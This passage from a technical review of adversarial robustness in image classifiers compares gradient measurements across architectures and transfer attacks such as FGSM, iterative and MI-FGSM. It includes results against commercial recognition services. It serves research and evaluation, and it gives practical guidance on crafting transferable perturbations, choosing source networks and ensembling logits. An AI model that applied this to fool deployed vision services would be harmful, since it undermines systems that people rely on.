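Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, measured input gradients on three architectures while investigating why their defence did worse on a transformer. They calculated the average L2 norm of the loss gradient for each batch of CIFAR10 pictures, then divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean:

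| Network | Relative variation |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.345 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.268 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.247 |

DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The transformer's gradients varied most relative to their average, but relative variation doesn't measure how large the gradients are. Batch averages of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 have the same relative variation as 80, 100 and 120. The table therefore doesn't show which network has the largest gradients or the closest decision boundary.

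Wei and colleagues interpret the higher value as a sign that the gradient landscape is noisier, making the worst perturbation harder to estimate. This evidence is indirect, because the measurement compares different pictures rather than nearby points around the same picture. A network that is very confident about some pictures and unsure about others will have widely varying loss gradients even if each gradient is stable locally. The cosine similarity that Benz and colleagues used measures local stability more directly. Batch size also affects the measurement, because averages over randomly chosen batches four times as large would vary about half as much for the same network.

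Wei and colleagues also say that vision transformers tend to underfit when trained from scratch on a dataset as small as CIFAR10. Poor training could explain some of the extra variation, and the same transformer might give a different value after pre-training on more images.

### Separating architecture from training

Regularisation can reverse the result of a comparison, as one of Galloway and colleagues' experiments shows. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 pixels per side, with and without batch normalisation and weight decay. These are the accuracies under 100 steps of BIM:

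| | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Without weight decay | 53.2% | 8.6% |
| With weight decay | 87.9% | 66.2% |

Batch normalisation reduced robustness in both rows. But someone who compared a normalised network trained with weight decay (66.2%) to an unnormalised one trained without it (53.2%) would conclude that normalisation increased it.

Training length also affects vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training past the point where the training loss reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but greatly increased the gradients and the vulnerability. If one architecture reaches that minimum in 50 epochs and another in 150, stopping both at 200 gives the first three times as much extra training. Random seeds also vary the results, and Adam and colleagues saw success rates differ greatly between networks with almost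 the same settings.

Many recent studies still vary architecture and training together, often for good reasons. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used a ResNet-101 with a shorter training schedule and three other networks trained for 300 epochs with a different optimiser and stronger augmentation. In *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026), the standard ResNet-18 and small transformer differ in optimiser, training length and weight decay, although the comparisons of robust training keep the architecture fixed. Differences in gradients between such networks would reflect both architecture and training.

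Researchers have tried two ways of separating the effect of architecture from that of training. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) trains every network with the same 300-epoch recipe by default, so that only the architecture varies, but it tests unusual pictures, not white-box attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tunes the settings for each combination of architecture and training method, and criticises earlier benchmarks for using one set of settings for all of them. Tuning is more practical because it shows how robust each architecture can be, but a shared recipe is better for isolating the effect of a single component, provided that networks with and without that component both train properly.

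### Setting up a fair comparison

The attack budget has to be on the same scale for every network. Many programs standardise pixel values before passing them to the network, which changes the scale of ε. Galloway and colleagues used ε = 0.03 for both SVHN and CIFAR10, but pixels ranged from −1 to 1 in SVHN and from −2 to 2 in CIFAR10. On a 0-to-1 scale, the budgets were 0.015 for SVHN and 0.0075 for CIFAR10, so the SVHN attack could change pixels by twice as much. Their comparisons within each dataset are still fair. Evaluators can avoid this problem by treating standardisation as part of the network and perturbing the original pixels. They should also use the same picture size, since both d and the effect of a given L2 budget depend on it.

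The evaluator then trains several networks of each architecture with different seeds, giving every architecture the same number of attempts to find good settings. The tests should use pictures that all the networks classify correctly. Otherwise, the more accurate architecture is tested on extra pictures that are probably closer to its decision boundary.

For each image, the evaluator records the margin to the nearest competing class, the dual norm of that margin's gradient (L1 for an L-infinity attack), and their ratio. Separate averages of the margin and the gradient norm aren't enough, because an image with a large gradient may also have a large margin. Recording the loss-gradient norm as well helps check for saturation.

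Finally, the attack shouldn't depend on the scale of the logits. FAB and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss don't, apart from rounding errors. Testing several perturbation budgets is better than testing one, since a single budget can reduce every network's accuracy to zero, as 4/255 did in the test by Bai and colleagues.

If one architecture has smaller ratios and the attack needs smaller perturbations across seeds, its boundaries are probably closer. If the ratios are similar but the perturbations differ, the slopes probably change differently on the way to the boundary. If a gap appears under cross-entropy PGD but not under the scale-independent attacks, logit scale is the likely cause.

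## Do these perturbations fool other models?

The attacks described so far use the gradients of the target, the model the attacker wants to fool. An attacker who can't compute those gradients can make adversarial examples on another model, the source, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they fool the target too.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the source model and also fool the target. Many papers instead divide by all the images attacked, including those on which the attack failed against the source. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, by Dong, Liao and colleagues, reports figures of this second kind for 1,000 ImageNet images. FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled that network on 72.3% of the images and the related Inception v4 on 28.2%. The iterative sign-gradient attack fooled Inception v3 on every image and Inception v4 on 22.8%. If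 every FGSM example that fooled Inception v4 also fooled Inception v3, FGSM's transfer rate by the first definition would be 28.2/72.3, or 39%, and its lead over the iterative attack would be 16 points instead of 5.

Errors on clean images can inflate the figure too. If the target already misclassifies 10% of them, a perturbation that has no effect still scores 10%. Dong and colleagues avoided this by using only images that all seven of their networks classify correctly.

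### When should a perturbation transfer?

The linear approximation used for white-box attacks also applies to the target. A perturbation δ changes the target's loss by about

δ · ∇ₓL_target(x)

The source determines δ and the target determines the gradient. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work this out for the best L2 attack on the source, which moves a distance ε along the source's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

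ε · ‖∇ₓL_target‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack on the target would raise the loss by ε · ‖∇ₓL_target‖₂, so cos θ is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. The size of the source's gradient cancels out, unless the attack takes raw gradient steps.

As before, the margin is a better guide to the boundary than the loss. If the attacker moves along the gradient of the source model's margin, the distance to the target's boundary is about the white-box distance divided by cos θ, where θ is now the angle between the two models' margin gradients.

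Suppose the source is the two-pixel model, with margin 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, and the target has margin 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. At the picture (0.9, 0.4), the target's margin is 1.2. The margin gradients are (3, −1) and (2, 1), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.71. The shortest distance from the picture to the target's boundary is 0.54, but the distance is 0.76 in the direction that lowers the source's margin fastest.

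A larger perturbation doesn't always transfer better. DeepFool's perturbation on the source, including the 2% overshoot, is (−0.612, 0.204), with an L2 length of 0.65. It stops short of the target's boundary, leaving a margin of 0.18. The sign attack's perturbation, (−0.6, 0.6), is longer at 0.85 but leaves a larger margin of 0.6, because raising x₂ makes the target more confident.

The target's gradient matters too. If the target's margin were 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3.2, it would still be 1.2 at this picture but would fall twice as fast, and DeepFool's perturbation would fool the target. Multiplying all the target's logits by a constant would still not change whether the perturbation fools it.

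### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s. They used an iterative gradient attack with an L2 limit, searching for the best step size at each iteration, and trained the source and target models on different images. For each of several learning algorithms, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks, they trained one model with strong regularisation and one with weak or no regularisation.

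Within each algorithm, the weakly regularised model had larger input gradients and was easier to fool with a white-box attack. The relationship didn't hold across algorithms, since the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across algorithms. One likely reason is that different algorithms produce scores on different scales.

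Gradient alignment, measured as the cosine between two models' gradients, can be compared across algorithms, unlike gradient size. Pairs of models with higher alignment had more similar perturbations, and attacks transferred between them caused a larger share of the errors that a white-box attack on the target would have caused. Measuring alignment requires the target's gradients, so it is more useful to researchers explaining transfer than to an attacker choosing a source model.

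An attacker can more easily control how stable the source model is. Demontis and colleagues retrained their sources on ten different samples of digits and measured how much the loss at a given point varied. Strongly regularised models varied less, and on average their adversarial examples transferred better at the same ε, even when the sources had only a fifth of the training images. A perturbation that exploits a quirk the source learned from its training sample is unlikely to work on a model without that quirk.

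The gradient formula can't explain every case of transfer. A decision tree compares pixel values with fixed thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Yet perturbations from most of the other models fooled forests of such trees. In one tree, a pixel value above 0.002 meant "8" and a lower value meant "9". The attack raised this pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to change the tree's answer from "9" to "8".

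### Why transfer can work better in one direction

The cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the source, but transfer rates often differ by direction. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the iterative sign-gradient attack fooled Inception v3 on 35.8% of images when Inception v4 was the source, but fooled Inception v4 on only 22.8% when Inception v3 was the source.

In their 2019 paper on gradient regularisation, Adam and colleagues attribute such differences at least partly to gradient magnitude. They trained pairs of LeNet networks on MNIST from the same initial weights but with different target values for the L2 norm of the true-class output's gradient. They then ran the iterative sign-gradient attack on one network and tested the results on the other. Network A always had a norm of 0.1:

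| Gradient norm of network B | Transfer from A to B | Transfer from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 83% | 56% |
| 3.0 | 78% | 28% |
| 5.0 | 76% | 18% |
| 7.0 | 77% | 14% |

The table only partly fits the first-order condition. In the last row, the network with the larger gradient is the easier target, as expected. But transfer from B to A fell from 82% to 14% while the target's gradient norm stayed at 0.1, so the target's gradient can't explain the fall. Transfer from A to B hardly changed although the target's gradient became 14 times larger.

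One possible explanation is that the gradients became less aligned as the difference between their norms grew. That would reduce transfer in both directions, but B's larger gradient would offset the reduction from A to B. Another is that networks with large gradients, like the weakly regularised models of Demontis and colleagues, are poor sources of transferable perturbations. Adam and colleagues left alignment out of this analysis because it is symmetric, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

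The perturbation budget is also a problem, because these attacks used an L-infinity budget of 1.0, which lets a pixel change from black to white. The linear approximation is unreliable for changes that large, and people may no longer recognise some of the changed digits.

In a second experiment, Adam and colleagues tested alignment directly by training pairs of networks with similar gradient norms and using a penalty to control the angle between their gradients. Without the penalty, the average cosine was 0.21 and the iterative sign-gradient attack transferred 27–31% of the time. Making the gradients perpendicular lowered transfer to 12–13%, and training them to be parallel raised it to 72–74%.

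When pairs of networks were trained to have opposite gradients, the average cosine between their gradients was −0.91, so a small step that fools one network should make the other more confident. The transfer rate was still 44–49%. Adam and colleagues suggest that the attack may overshoot a peak in the second network's confidence and reach a low-confidence region beyond it, which is plausible with such a large perturbation budget.

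### Do iterative attacks transfer worse than FGSM?

Dong and colleagues compared FGSM, the iterative sign-gradient attack and a version with momentum, MI-FGSM, all with an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They made examples on four ordinary ImageNet networks and tested them on those four and on three networks trained on adversarial examples. Averaging their results gives these success rates:

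| Attack | On the source | On other ordinary networks | On adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.4% | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Iterative sign-gradient | 99.5% | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% |

The iterative sign-gradient attack did much better than FGSM on the source network but beat it on only two of the 24 pairs of different networks. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The attack follows the source's gradient into a poor local maximum of the loss, which depends on details that other networks don't share.

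Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, used the same budget and similar networks but got a different ranking. The table shows the average accuracy that remained on the four ordinary networks other than the source, so lower numbers mean better transfer:

| Source | FGSM | Iterative sign-gradient | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.9% | 25.3% | – |
| Inception v3 | 66.6% | 70.2% | 51.4% |
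| Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.2% | 50.6% | 37.2% |
| ResNet v2 | 56.3% | 56.0% | 49.6% |

The iterative attack beat FGSM on 13 of these 16 pairs, although Zhou and colleagues repeat the common view that it transfers worse. Zhou and colleagues used the default settings of CleverHans, while Dong and colleagues took ten steps of ε/10, so the number and size of the steps may explain some of the difference. Momentum improved the average for every source model on which both groups tested it, so that result is better supported than the ranking of FGSM and the plain iterative attack.

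Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found support for the overfitting explanation in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*. They ran the iterative sign-gradient attack on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and compared the source's gradient with the target's during the attack. After the first few iterations, the two gradients pointed in increasingly different directions.

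Li and colleagues also traced where the difference came from. The input gradient depends on the errors in the network's probabilities and on which ReLU units are active. When they replaced either of these in the source's calculation with the target's values, the examples transferred much better. The probabilities mattered more in the early iterations, and the ReLU units slightly more at the end. The attack fools the source sooner than the target, so their probabilities diverge, which makes their gradients diverge further.

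To reduce this effect, Li and colleagues computed each gradient as if the perturbation had changed the network's internal signals less than it had. In this calculation, the source model's prediction was less wrong and its gradient stayed closer to the target model's. After 100 iterations, the success rate on the target was 4 percentage points higher.

### Comparing perturbations of equal size

Overfitting may not be the only reason for FGSM's advantage in Dong and colleagues' results. Both attacks had the same per-pixel budget, but the iterative attack changes some pixels by less than the budget allows, so FGSM's perturbations were probably larger in the L2 norm.

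Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, made the sizes more equal. They ran each attack well past the point where it fooled the source, clipped the perturbation to a chosen L-infinity size and rounded the pixels to whole numbers. They tested FGSM, the iterative sign-gradient attack and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on VGG and Inception networks. These are the success rates for the strongest source of each attack:

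| Clipping limit (0–255 scale) | FGSM | Iterative sign-gradient | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 30 | 71% | 81% | 71% |
| 40 | 77% | 86% | 77% |
| 70 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

When the perturbations were closer in size, the iterative attack matched or beat FGSM at nearly every limit. This suggests that its weaker results elsewhere come partly from making smaller changes.

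However, these averages overstate transfer because they include the source itself. FGSM's best source was a combination of VGG16 and VGG19. If its examples always fooled those two networks, the two would contribute about 40 points to the average, and the rate on the Inception networks at a limit of 10 would be only about 10%. The iterative attack's higher average could also come partly from fooling its own source more often.

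None of these comparisons include the iterative gradient attack. Demontis and colleagues used a version of it but didn't run a sign attack on the same models, so their results don't show which of the two transfers better.

### How momentum improves transfer

MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients and uses its sign for each step:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

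The total starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Dong and colleagues used μ = 1, which keeps all of it, and took ten steps of size α = ε/10. With μ = 0, the attack is the ordinary iterative sign-gradient attack.

Suppose one pixel's slopes over five steps, after the division, are in the proportions 3, 2, −1, 2 and −1. The ordinary attack raises the pixel three times and lowers it twice, for a net change of one step. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5, so MI-FGSM raises the pixel every time. In the running total, a direction that is useful over much of the path outweighs brief reversals, which are more likely to reflect details of the source model.

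Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps the largest from dominating the total. While the source model is still confident, saturation can make its gradients thousands of times smaller than they are later. Without the division, those early gradients would contribute almost nothing, even though they come from the part of the path where Li and colleagues found the source and target models most closely aligned.

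Momentum also makes the perturbation larger, since fewer pixels move back and forth. In the example, the pixel changes by five steps instead of one. But MI-FGSM fooled other ordinary networks almost twice as often as FGSM at the same ε, even though it can't change a pixel by more than FGSM does. Size therefore can't explain the whole improvement, and MI-FGSM must also have found better directions.

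An attacker can use several source networks at once to look for directions they share. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of several networks and attacked the combination. They found this worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses. A network with much larger logits than the others would dominate the average, so an attacker may need to rescale the logits first. But in Petrov and Hospedales's tests, a combination of Inception networks was a better source than its members for FGSM but not for the iterative sign-gradient attack, and combinations were the worst sources for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

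### Does DeepFool stop too soon?

DeepFool usually stops just past the source model's decision boundary, so the attack can fail on a target model whose boundary is only slightly different. Its perturbations are also very small. On one sample image, Petrov and Hospedales recorded the mean squared change at which several Foolbox attacks first succeeded. The iterative gradient attack's value was 137 times DeepFool's, which makes its L2 norm about 12 times as large. Directly comparing the two attacks' transfer rates would therefore mostly measure the effect of perturbation size.

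The best test would be to lengthen DeepFool's perturbations to the L2 norm of FGSM's and see whether they then transfer equally well. Two similar tests used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which can also stop close to the boundary, but their results disagree. Petrov and Hospedales set the attack to continue until the source model was confidently wrong, and after clipping, its examples transferred about as well as FGSM's. This supports the idea that stopping early is the main problem.

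After the attack finished, Zhou and colleagues scaled its perturbations up to an L-infinity size of 16. The other four networks averaged 91.0% accuracy on examples made on Inception v3, so the attack did no better than random noise of the same size, which left accuracy at 89.6%. But an L2 attack can change some pixels much more than others, so scaling the largest change to 16 may leave most pixels almost untouched, whereas clipping a large perturbation brings many pixels up to the limit. The two tests had the same L-infinity size but probably different L2 sizes.

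### Tests on commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent adversarial examples to the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). They used nine attacks and many versions of the source networks, 180 combinations in all, and applied each combination to the same 200 photographs per task. The two tasks were to recognise objects from ten ImageNet classes and to classify the gender of faces.

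Each service returns several labels with confidence scores, and its labels differ from ImageNet's, so Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand. They counted an error when none of these labels scored above a threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two services. They divided the number of errors by the number of examples sent, including any that had failed to fool the source model.

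With ResNet source models, FGSM caused errors in object recognition 7 percentage points more often than PGD and 12 points more often than DeepFool. It was also the most successful at making the services misclassify gender. But if success means that the service returns the same wrong label as the source model, the three attacks were about equally successful on objects, so DeepFool's direction may be no worse than the others'.

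Mao and colleagues found that the L2 norm of a perturbation had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the error rate, while the L-infinity norm's correlation was at most 0.41. To test the effect of size, they raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 at random, repeating this until the pattern fooled the source or they had made 1,000 attempts. This gives the largest possible L2 norm for an L-infinity size of 0.1 without using any gradients. The table compares the resulting error rates with estimates for FGSM, calculated from Mao and colleagues' regression for ResNet sources without pre-training or extra training data:

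| Service | Average of all attacks | FGSM (estimate) | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23% | 31% | 39% |
| Baidu | 19% | 27% | 37% |
| AWS | 7% | 15% | 17% |
| Aliyun | 6% | 14% | 25% |

The random patterns did at least as well as FGSM on every service. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore be ordinary image degradation, which lowers the correct label's score below the threshold. Some errors would also have occurred without an attack, because the services don't recognise every clean photograph.

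Gradients can still help perturbations transfer. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, random noise of size 16 reduced Inception v4's accuracy only from 97.6% to 94.6%, while FGSM examples made on VGG16 reduced it to 44.0%. Transfer tests should include random noise of the same L2 norm to show how much of the effect depends on direction.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether examples transfer better when the source is more confident in its wrong answer. Transfer success had no clear relationship with the usual measure of this confidence, the gap between the source's two largest logits, but it did have one with the gap between the two largest probabilities. The logit gap is unreliable for comparing sources because it depends on the scale of each network's logits. Mao and colleagues note that the probability gap changes much less with scale.

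### Choosing a source network

VGG networks were the best sources in two of the comparisons. Every attack that Zhou and colleagues tested transferred better from VGG16 than from their other sources, and Petrov and Hospedales found that VGG16 and VGG19 were better sources than the individual Inception networks. Zhou and colleagues report that VGG's input gradients are several orders of magnitude larger than those of more complex networks. This difference can't directly explain why sign attacks transfer well from VGG, because they discard the gradient's size. The difference might matter indirectly if the other networks' gradients are small enough for rounding errors to change their signs.

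The advantage didn't carry over to the commercial services, where Mao and colleagues found that no architecture was consistently the best source. Their results also complicate the advice to use simple sources. Among VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, the 16-layer network caused about 8 points more errors than the others. On object recognition, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers worked equally well as sources. Demontis and colleagues varied mainly the strength of regularisation, and a deep network can still have a smooth, stable loss, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

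Batch normalisation affects the choice as well. Benz and colleagues report that it makes networks more vulnerable to white-box attacks but reduces transfer. This fits their measurements, which show that a normalised network's gradient changes direction quickly around a picture, since a direction that changes after a little noise is less likely to suit another model.

The ImageNet sources in these comparisons are all convolutional networks, mostly designs from 2014 to 2016, and the companies have probably changed their services since Mao and colleagues tested them. So the success rates may differ considerably for current models, especially when one of the two networks is a transformer.
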